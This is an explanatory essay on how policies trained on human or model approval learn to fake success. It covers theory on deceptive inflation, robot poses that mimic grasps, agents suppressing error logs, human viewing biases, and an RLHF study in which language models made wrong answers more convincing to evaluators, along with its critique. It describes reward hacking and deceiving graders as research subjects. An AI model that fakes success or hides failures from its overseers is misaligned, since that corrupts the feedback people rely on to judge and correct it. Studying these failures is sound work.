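The grader in these experiments was a formula that generated choices with the probabilities the theory assumes. The reward model learned from 28 pairs of executions, and all ten repetitions gave the same policy. When Lang and colleagues varied the grader's belief and the size of the penalties, the policy switched exactly where the algebra predicted in the CUDA task and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy task. This is a good check on the algebra, but it isn't evidence about how real people read logs or watch video.

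### A pose that looks like a grasp

The same arithmetic applies to grading from a camera. In an invented example, a robot can try to pick up a cup, which succeeds with probability *s* = 0.6 and otherwise visibly misses. It can also position its hand so that it appears to hold the cup without grasping it, as the simulated hand of 2017 did, and this looks identical to a successful grasp. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. When the picture looks like a grasp, the grader believes it with probability *q*.

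The pose scores *q* every time. The honest attempt scores *q* when it works and 0 when it misses, and it works 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6*q*. The pose therefore wins at every *q* above 0 and ties at *q* = 0. A more suspicious grader doesn't change this, because it marks down real grasps by the same proportion as fakes. Suspicion did help with the CUDA task, because an open failure leaves a message that keeps its score however suspicious the grader becomes. An honest grasp, like the quiet NumPy installation, leaves nothing that sets it apart from a fake.

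With *q* = 0.5 in the theorem, the grader overestimates the pose by 0.5 and underestimates the honest policy by 0.3 on average. The pose therefore counts as deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, because it performs worse than the honest policy and the grader underestimates it less. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests, so it includes a fake grasp. The policy that skipped NumPy meets both definitions for the same reason.

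Now add a second camera that exposes the pose with probability *d*, depending on where the cup happens to stand. An exposed pose scores 0. The pose now averages (1 − *d*) × *q*, against *s* × *q* for the honest attempt, so honesty wins only if

d > 1 − s

With *s* = 0.6, the second camera has to expose more than 40% of the poses, and if the task is hard and *s* = 0.1, more than 90%. The incentive to fake is strongest when the policy is worst at the task, usually early in training. Most of its executions then score nothing, and training can replace them with anything that scores more, including false successes, as Luo and colleagues found with their drawer-opening robot. The required share falls as a policy improves, but a policy that discovers the pose early may stop practising real grasps and never improve.

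This calculation is a little hard on the second camera, because it assumes that the new view only exposes fakes. Suppose it also confirms real grasps with the same probability *d*, raising their score from *q* to 1. The condition becomes

d > (1 − s)q / (s + (1 − s)q)

At *q* = 0.5, the threshold drops from 40% to 25% for the easier task, but only from 90% to about 82% for the harder one. Suspicion now helps because it lowers the score of unconfirmed pictures but not of confirmed grasps.

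A penalty for exposure lowers the threshold much further. If an exposed pose scores −*c* instead of 0, and the second camera again only exposes fakes, honesty wins when

d > (1 − s) × q / (q + c)

| Honest success rate | No penalty | Penalty 1, q = 1 | Penalty 1, q = 0.5 | Penalty 4, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 30% | 18% |

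When graders compare pairs of clips, they can penalize an exposed pose only by ranking it below an ordinary miss. Under the choice formula from 2017, a penalty of 1 corresponds to preferring the miss 73% of the time. A grader who considers both failures equally bad applies no penalty.

Honest policies are also penalized if the second view sometimes makes a real grasp look fake. If this happens to a share *f* of real grasps, the required exposure rate rises by *s* × *f*, however large the penalty. With *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 5%, that adds three percentage points, which is tolerable. An extreme penalty is a bigger danger. At *q* = 1 and *f* = 5%, a penalty above 19 gives even a successful grasp a negative average score, so the policy scores best by not trying.

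Li and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for a set-up with a monitor that looks for deception, a verifier that checks the monitor's claims, and a penalty for each confirmed claim. If the verifier is perfect, the policy has no incentive to deceive as long as the expected penalty exceeds the extra grading error that deception brings. The camera example requires less, because the penalty only has to cancel the pose's lead in apparent score. Li and colleagues trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters this way on role-playing, search and online shopping tasks. In role-playing, the method reduced deception 26% better than the strongest alternative. However, their monitor read the complete record of the model's actions. A robot's monitor with the same blocked camera as the grader would not detect the deception.

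### Knowing what the grader believed

Another approach is to leave the recording as it is and correct for the grader's belief. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the 2017 hand. If the training software could account for the fact that the grader mistook the hovering hand for a grasp, it could attribute the approval to grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

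Lang and colleagues had already proved a limit to this in their Theorem 5.2. If the software knows the grader's belief exactly and has unlimited comparisons, it can work out how the grader values each recording, but that value is an average over the executions that could have produced the recording. In the camera example with *q* = 0.5, a picture that looks like a grasp scores 0.5. Three different graders would give that score and make the same choices in every comparison: one who values a grasp at 1 and a pose at 0, one who values the pose at 1 and the grasp at 0, and one who values both at 0.5.

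In general, the choices are compatible with any return function of the form

G + G′ + constant

where G′ meets two conditions. It must average out to zero under the grader's belief for every possible recording, and it must come from adding up rewards for individual states, as G does. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons settle what the grader wants.

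The condition about individual states can still make the method work. Suppose other clips show the empty gripper in plain view, and the grader scores them 0. If an empty gripper is worth the same wherever it appears, the pose must also be worth 0. The ambiguous picture scores 0.5 and has a 50% chance of showing a grasp, so a grasp must be worth 1. The same reasoning applies to the NumPy task. Other logs establish the value of stopping, and we can then infer the value of a quiet success from the silent log.

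In the CUDA task, the log of a successful installation doesn't show whether the agent suppressed errors. If the grader considers both equally likely, the feedback fits the true values, 11 with errors suppressed and 11 without, but it also fits values of 21 and 1, because both pairs average 11. Software that inferred the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the grader.

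This explains the fourth column of the experimental results. Modelling the grader's belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, but failed in the CUDA case where the chance of success was 50%. Ambiguity also remained in the other CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck, so only the two NumPy cases are real successes for the method. In another of their examples, some of the goals that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem.

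Even without ambiguity, somebody has to specify the belief. A further theorem shows that if the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes about the belief cause only small mistakes about the goal. But the belief in this model assigns a probability to every possible course of events, and nobody could write that down for a real kitchen. The corrected reward also applies to what really happened, so the training software needs access to the true state. A simulator provides that, but a real robot would need sensors that can distinguish a grasp from a pose.

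Lang and Forré replace the long list of probabilities with a short list of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. An execution has each feature to some degree, and the grader has a belief about that degree. The execution's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the grader likes it. The ambiguity disappears if the grader's beliefs about the available recordings vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

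In one example, a person reviews computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses the only flaw among them. None of the scores then depends on how much the reviewer dislikes flaws, so a goal that rewards flaws fits the feedback. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that the reviewer notices rules out that goal, even though the reviewer still misjudges the earlier piece. So the grader doesn't have to be right every time, but the software does have to know which flaw the grader missed, which is difficult.

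Lang and Forré don't think anyone could list a real person's features exactly. They prove that a richer model would be enough, provided it can represent everything the person's own features can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which researchers have had some success translating into concepts that people understand. The paper is purely theoretical. The translation would also have to capture the grader's mistaken beliefs, as well as what happened.

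### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 4.5 requires each execution to produce one fixed recording. Real recordings vary, for instance because software picks the start of a clip at random. The proof then fails, because averaging people's choices is not the same as averaging their scores. Suppose an execution's clip looks worth 6 half the time and 0 the other half, and graders compare it with a clip worth 0. They choose it 99.8% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or about 75% overall. Standard RLHF would infer a value of about 1.1 from that rate, although the average score is 3. Training would still favour executions that look good to graders, but J_obs would no longer be exactly the quantity it maximizes.

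The theory also assumes that people average over possibilities and then choose with probabilities that follow the formula from 2017. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't do this, but they regard the assumption as generous to RLHF. One of their examples, which has the same structure as the pose, suggests that a different way of choosing wouldn't help. Suppose the grader, for any reason, gives a score of *x* to a picture that looks like a grasp and *y* to a visible miss. The pose always scores *x*, and doing nothing always scores *y*. The honest attempt gets a mixture of the two, so its score lies between them. The pose wins if *x* is higher, and doing nothing wins if *y* is higher. As long as real and fake grasps look the same, no way of scoring the pictures can put the honest attempt first.

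The most important assumption is that the grader doesn't know the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if the grader knows exactly how the policy behaves, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, apparent and true performance are equal. In the camera example, such a grader would set *q* to 0 for a policy that poses and to 1 for a policy that makes honest attempts, which gives the true scores of 0 and 0.6. Unlike a generally suspicious grader, this one chooses *q* according to which policy made the recording. A person who knew the policy that well could grade it without watching anything, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and for neural networks it surely is.

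*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that it would also be enough to know the policy's starting point and the rule training uses to update it. The paper mainly studies *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows at first, and the person acts on what the assistant reveals instead of just grading the assistant.

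This can reverse the incentive to hide errors. In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on. Its reward depends on how the experiment turns out, so a false impression of success would lower its reward.

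Even so, a helpful assistant sometimes has reason to restrict what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues describe one that knows which versions of CUDA will work and hides the others from the user's list. In another example, the user chooses between two command options, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a manual that gives the exact value, or a summary that shows only which option is better. If the user is more likely to choose wrongly when the stakes look small, as the 2017 formula implies, the user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

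The difference is tiny, but it means that a policy can withhold information without working against the person. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person responds in the best possible way, an assistant never needs to withhold anything as long as it has no private information or can freely share that information with the person. If the person makes mistakes, as in the manual example, the assistant may need to withhold something even if it has no private information. A robot policy that reads its own joint and force sensors has private information, and a grader who receives only a video clip cannot ask for it.

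## How well do people judge from limited video, and can training make them worse?

How much a policy gains from looking successful depends on what the grader believes after watching the recording. The calculations above treated that belief as a given number. Psychologists have studied how viewers form such beliefs, mostly in sport and criminal justice, where people must often judge a fast event from one position or from a replay. They found that changing the camera position or playback speed can change people's verdict on the same event.

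### Standing in the wrong place

In football, an attacker is offside if they are closer to the goal than the last defender, not counting the goalkeeper, when a teammate passes them the ball. An assistant referee judges this from the touchline, looking across the pitch. *Errors in judging 'offside' in football* (Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues, 2000) attributed wrong calls to the misleading view an assistant gets when they aren't level with the last defender.

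Suppose the defender is 10 m from the touchline and the attacker 30 m, and the two are exactly level. The assistant has run 1 m too far towards the goal. The line of sight through the defender then slants back by 1 m for every 10 m across the pitch, so by the time it reaches the attacker it is 2 m behind the true offside line, and the attacker looks 2 m offside. In general,

apparent error = assistant's displacement × (attacker's distance / defender's distance − 1)

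If the attacker is 5 m from the touchline, the result is −0.5 m, so an attacker who is half a metre offside looks level. The same misplaced assistant will therefore flag onside attackers on the far side and miss offside ones on the near side, however hard they concentrate. An attacker who noticed where the assistant tended to stand could choose which side to run on, much as a policy can settle on a pose that looks successful from the camera's position.

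Other researchers doubted that optics explains most of the errors. In 2006, Helsen, Gilis and Weston pointed to the *flash-lag effect*, in which people see a moving object as further along than it was when a brief event occurred. If that event is the pass, a sprinting attacker will seem too far forward even to an assistant referee in the perfect position. After Oudejans and two colleagues objected, *Helsen, Gilis, and Weston (2006) do not err in questioning the optical error hypothesis* (2007) replied that optics was not the only major explanation. Gilis, Helsen and colleagues then tested international and Belgian assistant referees on the pitch, with computer animations and with match video, and reported results that supported flash-lag.

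Both explanations can be right. A frozen or slowed picture may correct for flash-lag, but only a change of position removes the optical error.

### Who is in the picture

Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, showed students a confession filmed from different camera positions. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect thought the police had used the least coercion, those who saw mainly the detective thought they had used the most, and those who saw both equally came in between. Only 24 students took part, too few to say much about the size of the effect, but Lassiter and others later found it in a long series of experiments. The New York Times reports that jurors who can't see the interrogator are less likely to call an interrogation coercive, even when the interrogator explicitly threatens the suspect. The recording includes the threat, so these jurors are misreading evidence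 they have.

Police body cameras raise a similar problem, because the wearer is mostly out of shot. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, compared the two kinds of footage in eight experiments. In the first, 250 people watched real footage of two shootings and a broken car window. On a seven-point scale, viewers of body camera footage rated the officers' intent at 5.10 on average, while viewers of dashboard footage of the same incidents rated it at 5.61. This difference was small to moderate (0.43 standard deviations), and the difference in recommended punishment was larger (0.76). The difference in judged intent also appeared when the team staged a collision between two people and filmed it with both cameras at once.

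The sixth experiment is the most useful here because the right answer was known. Actors deliberately tipped over a cup, dropped a magazine, kicked over a bin and pulled down a stuffed animal. Viewers rated intent at 6.40 from the dashboard position and 6.46 from a body camera that showed the wearer's arms or feet. When the body camera showed no part of the wearer, the rating fell to 4.97. Turner and colleagues conclude that people attribute less intent to someone they can't see. Adding the wearer's name and photograph to the footage in the next experiment made almost no difference (5.48, against 5.42 without), so viewers apparently needed to see the limbs move.

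A follow-up, *Look there!*, also found in its first study that body camera footage leads viewers to judge officers differently. Turner and colleagues cite a mock-jury study in which people's existing attitudes to the police also influenced their interpretation, with or without video. Their own last experiment involved 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois. Those who read a police report and watched the body camera video rated the officer's intent higher than those who only read the report, but fewer of them would have indicted the officer for assault (49% against 73%). The team had not expected this and could only speculate about the reason.

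A robot's wrist camera is roughly like a body camera, since it shows the object and little of the arm. The ratings probably don't apply directly to robots, because graders rarely ask about a robot's intent. But they do ask whether the robot caused something, such as a cup falling over, and it seems plausible that a viewer who can't see the arm would be less likely to blame the robot.

### Slow motion

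Slow motion gives the viewer more time to see what happened, but also makes it look as if the person in the video had more time to think. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested this with surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a fatal shooting. People who watched it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman fired intentionally. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), the researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of 12. Of these, 39 would have started out unanimous for conviction if they had watched at normal speed, and 150 if they had watched in slow motion.

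The fourfold increase in unanimous juries reflects a much smaller change in individual viewers. If jurors are drawn independently, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 correspond to about 76% of viewers favouring conviction (0.76 to the twelfth power is about 0.04), and 150 correspond to about 85%. A shift of nine percentage points per person quadruples the number of unanimous juries because all twelve jurors share the bias. A shared bias is also amplified when several graders vote on a clip. If each grader has a 60% chance of approving a particular fake, a majority of nine approves it 73% of the time.

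Caruso's team also showed people an American football tackle, with the same result. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, objected that this experiment used a single clip and non-expert viewers recruited online.

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) had already tested 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee judged 60 tackles from international matches, half at normal speed and half at a quarter of normal speed. They agreed with an expert panel 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference that could easily be chance. But their errors shifted in slow motion, which multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5.

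The published coefficients show how accuracy can stay level while this happens. For a tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, the fitted model gives a typical referee a 6% chance of showing red at normal speed and 13% in slow motion. The chance of showing no card drops from 13% to 6%, so the chance of yellow stays at 81%. Harsh mistakes become more likely and lenient ones less likely, but the percentage of correct decisions doesn't reveal the change.

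Mather and Breivik then tested 80 of the 100 officials who referee or assist in England's top two divisions, again with 60 incidents, and did not find the same bias. (Breivik works for the organisation that employs the officials.) Overall, the officials called 54% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed. Slow motion made red-card offences look worse and yellow-card offences look milder, which would make the two easier to tell apart. Whether the officials watched a wide or a close view made no difference.

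Differences between the studies might explain the disagreement. Spitz and colleagues showed each clip once, and the slow version had the same content but lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik showed two clips per incident, all six seconds long, so the slow versions left out more of the build-up. They also measured severity by the original referee's card, whereas Spitz and colleagues used a panel with access to replays. We can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered.

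In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022) fixed their hypotheses and sample size before collecting data. Forty people, almost none of them referees, watched four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed. They rated the fouls as more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, by 0.48 standard deviations. When the researchers included all 102 participants, the effect shrank to 0.28. They point out that nobody knows how intentional the fouls really were, so people may underestimate intent at normal speed.

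People seem to judge questions of fact better in slow motion. Hüttner and colleagues' viewers missed about 16% of the fouls, and they spotted more in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which referees judged more accurately in slow motion whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where many players jostle at once. They also cite Gilis's finding that assistant referees judge offside better at slower speeds. By analogy, slow playback should help a grader decide whether a robot's gripper touched a vase. I would be less confident that it helps the grader decide whether the robot handled the vase roughly, which is closer to judging the severity of a tackle.

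### The missing number for robot video

None of these experiments gives an error rate for people who grade robots from video. The referees' 61% is no substitute, because the researchers chose difficult tackles and the rules are open to interpretation. The 10% rate of random answers in the 2017 work on simulated robots was an assumption built into the reward model.

Measuring how often graders are wrong would require people to label attempts from the recording alone, while someone at the scene or a reliable sensor established what happened. The results should separate failures that graders approve from successes that they reject, because only approved failures reward a policy for failing. Even a low rate of false approval matters when the policy usually fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and graders approve every success and 10% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they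 approve 10 successes and 9 failures, so almost half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

A small test would give only a rough estimate of how often graders approve failed executions. If they approve 5 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The estimate would also apply only to the policies tested. A policy trained on the graders' approval might fail in ways that are harder to spot.

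### After training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in text and code. They compared how well people judged answers from small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators which version of the model had produced an answer.

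The researchers trained the models on substitutes for the evaluators' verdicts. For the passages, the reward came either from a reward model trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments or from a general one trained on people's votes between chatbots. Programming had too little human data for this. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

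| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

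Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance because the material they were judging had changed, not because their own abilities had.

Wen and colleagues found that the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence before training, while afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. The programs it wrote after training were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though evaluators' tests were not used in training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead in a comparison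 run, that model's accuracy improved and its errors fooled people much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the passage task was close to impossible during training. The software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to under 500. An AI model that checked the shortened passages judged 86–88% of them insufficient to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct.

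Chandna and colleagues reran the case with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passage, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing passages. But when they reran the original set-up, accuracy fell while the reward rose, and when they used the new model without the passages, accuracy hardly improved but didn't fall. The missing passages can therefore explain why the model learned so little, but not, by themselves, why the old model got worse.

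The critique is weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study for either task. Wen's team defended the design in a response printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They wrote that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

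The critique seems right that the passage results don't show what a competently run RLHF pipeline does. Even so, people did approve more of the wrong answers, and they had the passage in front of them. The flaw in the set-up is also relevant to grading from recordings, because a reward model without the passage resembles a grader whose camera doesn't show the gripper. The experiment supports the idea that training on approval can make failures more convincing. It tested people on text and code under time limits of 3 and 10 minutes, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often a robot on video would fool people.

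### Do people learn the trick?

Graders sometimes notice false success after a while. OpenAI's researchers, for example, saw that the simulated hand only seemed to grasp, and they added lines to the scene. The experiments offer some evidence on whether a warning, expertise or more time would help graders in general.

Warnings helped a little with slow motion. Caruso's team told some viewers how much time had passed, which reduced the bias without removing it. Showing the footage at both speeds had a similarly modest effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*. Hüttner and colleagues showed half their viewers the playback speed on screen. In the full sample, these viewers gave lower intent ratings at every speed, but slowing the video raised their ratings as much as it raised the other viewers'. A grader who became more cautious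 in this way after a warning about faked grasps would mark down real grasps too, and as the earlier calculations showed, that leaves the fake as attractive as before.

The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. The New York Times reports that the camera bias in confessions also affects judges and police interrogators. Elite referees gave harsher cards when watching in slow motion in Spitz and colleagues' experiment, but not in Mather and Breivik's. The evidence on offside calls is more encouraging. Assistant referees tend to flag too often because they see the attacker as further forward than he is, and some training programmes teach them to allow for this. Spitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which assistants improved after practising on clips whose speed was gradually reduced, while groups that trained with other speeds did not. But trainers can establish whether a player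 was offside and tell the assistant, whereas a robot grader who never finds out which approved grasps were fake gets no such feedback to learn from.

More time should help when the deciding fact is available. Groups of three to five people, reading without a time limit, produced the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' passages, so careful readers could apparently find them. The evaluators used their full three minutes, and some would probably have done better with thirty, but nobody varied the limit. When they judged programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer on those the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

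These experiments all used fixed clips or finished models. In real training, graders and policy can keep adapting to each other. Cabi and colleagues, for example, had a person relabel the recordings in which their robot arm had exploited the reward model. Relabelling helps only if the footage shows the failure.

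## Do automated graders watching the same video do better?

Developers increasingly grade robot videos with *vision-language models*, AI models that take both images and text as input. The model receives frames from the recording and a description of the task, and returns a score. This saves a lot of labour. Each training run in Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening experiments used 5,040 executions, and a person who spent 20 seconds on each would need 28 hours to grade them all. Automated grading doesn't always save time, though. When Schroeder and colleagues timed their graders, GPT-5 took about nine seconds per frame and their own model, SOLE-R1, took one.

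An automated grader gets the same recording as a person, and often only part of it, so it can do better only by interpreting the footage more accurately or by guessing better about what the footage leaves out.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared a person with two models as graders by training a real robot arm on the scores of each. The models were RoboReward 8B, the paper's own model, which grades an execution from 1 to 5, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The table shows how often the robot then succeeded in 20 trials.

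| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, but the gap between the person and Gemini on the first task (15 successes against 2) is almost certainly too large for that. The person gave a pass or fail while the models gave grades, so the results depend on the scoring format as well as accuracy.

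Lee and colleagues also tested 22 models on 2,831 examples with human-verified grades. RoboReward 8B had the smallest average error, 0.67 of a grade, and GPT-5's was 0.81. Errors differed greatly between settings. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 of a grade on recordings from one laboratory and by 1.37 on recordings from another.

### When the deciding fact is out of view

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, that tests separately for missing evidence. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators worked out what had happened from whichever videos showed it, and separately labelled each video as sufficient, partial or insufficient for judging the task on its own. They labelled 715 videos sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient, so 36%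 were less than sufficient. The team selected attempts with a mixture of outcomes, so this figure may be different for robot video in general.

They tested 27 graders: 19 specialised for robots, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one, Jev 1.14, that chooses between fixed answers. The main test measures whether a grader's score moves in the right direction when the robot makes progress or has a setback. Its measure, Macro-F1, averages the accuracy on progress and on setbacks, penalising both missed changes and false alarms. A perfect grader scores 1, while one that always outputs "progress" scores 0.474 because 90% of the changes are progress.

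To isolate the effect of the camera, Liang and colleagues compared each of 347 partial or insufficient views with a sufficient view of the same execution. Of the 26 graders compared, 24 did worse with the partial or insufficient views.

| Grader | Macro-F1, sufficient view | Macro-F1, reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.389 | 0.294 |
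| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Scores are modest even with a good view, mainly because the graders miss most setbacks or report many that didn't happen. Some of the drop under reduced views may be unfair to the graders, because the test counts an unchanged rating as an error even when nothing visible has changed and keeping the same rating is sensible.

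Missing evidence can also make a success look like a failure. In one execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. A policy trained on scores from the wrist view would have received almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

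### No button for "can't tell"

None of the graders could report that a view was insufficient. The specialised models return a score for whatever footage they receive. The general-purpose models might have been able to report the problem, but the test didn't let them. In one version, the model compares two frames and must answer whether the task moved forward or backward, even if the images are ambiguous. In the other, it receives the whole video, sampled once per second, and must give a percentage for every frame. The test therefore doesn't show how well the general-purpose models would use a "can't tell" option like the one human graders had in 2017.

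Forcing an answer has the clearest effect in 22 videos that show nothing of the task. When six of the seven general-purpose models had to choose between forward and backward, they chose forward for 55–99% of the changes, and Jev 1.14 did so for 96%. When the same models gave percentages for the whole video, they kept the score almost constant and raised it in at most 7% of cases. Three specialised graders, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, reported progress 60–66% of the time, although their scores could have stayed the same.

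These defaults would matter in training, just as how the grader interpreted a log with no relevant entries mattered for the software agent. If a grader reports progress whenever it has no evidence, a policy can earn reward by working out of view. Holding the score constant in those cases removes that incentive, but then real progress out of view earns nothing.

### What extra cameras add

Liang and colleagues also gave some graders the other views of the same execution. The four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which compares images from before and after a movement, gained 0.07–0.10 in Macro-F1, and SOLE-R1 gained 0.05. All five did better with a reduced view plus two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain comes from the fact that it takes three images as input, so in the single-camera test the researchers gave it three copies of the same one.

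GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared two moments from three cameras. It gained almost as much on clips where each of the three views was enough by itself. Extra cameras therefore seem to reduce misreading as well as supply missing information.

Flora-Rewarder did not improve with the added views. Following its documentation, the researchers tiled the views into a single picture, and its Macro-F1 changed by −0.01, which could be chance. The added views helped when the original camera showed nothing of the task, but hurt when it already showed the deciding fact. Tiling leaves fewer pixels for each view, which may be part of the reason. Schroeder and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5 and Gemini. Policies trained using these models were better when the models saw only an outside view than when they also saw a wrist view. Given a combined picture, the models sometimes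 described several robots instead of one.

Averaging the scores from separate cameras is a simple way to avoid such confusion, but it gives a blocked camera as much influence as a clear one. If the clear view scores 0.9 and the blocked view 0.3, the average is 0.6, which discards information the grader had. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead adapted Robometer, a reward model for robots, to process images from both cameras together before scoring them. It also gave the model each camera's position and direction.

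On four simulated tasks, this reduced the error in estimated progress by 41–69% compared with averaging the scores of a model trained on single views. When the robot had to pick up a cube, for example, averaging the scores from two cameras gave an error of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than one camera, while processing the images together gave 0.03. Most of the improvement came from processing the images together, and the camera positions contributed less. On a real arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the average error over three tasks fell by 21%, from 0.103 to 0.081.

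These results show that two views can contain information that averaging throws away. They are weaker evidence about detecting false success, because the real recordings contained only successful demonstrations and were labelled on the assumption that progress rises steadily with time. Each comparison also used a single training run, and Tu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the scores.

### Wrong scores in plain view

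An extra camera doesn't help much if the grader misreads what is already in the picture. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot made the motion of watering a plant but didn't water it, and the can later tipped over. Six of the nine graders shown kept or raised their scores after the failed watering. In another example, a robot put a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 still scored it as full progress. That clip came from the wrist camera, so the view may have contributed to the error.

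The wrong basket is part of a wider pattern. When the general-purpose models scored whole videos, they detected 12–39% of the setbacks after a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those after a placement in the wrong location. Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress unless the grader checks it against the instruction.

Graders also tend to give higher scores simply because more time has passed. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 executions in which the robot lost progress at some point or never finished. For 17 of the 27 graders, the score followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these executions. The usual tests can miss this. One popular measure checks only whether scores rise during successful videos, so a grader that tracked nothing but elapsed time would get a perfect result.

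### When a policy trains on the scores

A benchmark of fixed videos can't show how a policy will respond to a grader's mistakes. To study this, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, the highest progress that the grader reported, with *true success*, which they measured independently. Policies that failed under GPT-5 or Gemini usually had high perceived success, whereas those that failed under SOLE-R1 usually had low perceived success. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks under SOLE-R1, compared with seven under GPT-5 and five under Gemini. The GPT-5 and Gemini models date from 2025, and newer general-purpose models may be harder to exploit.

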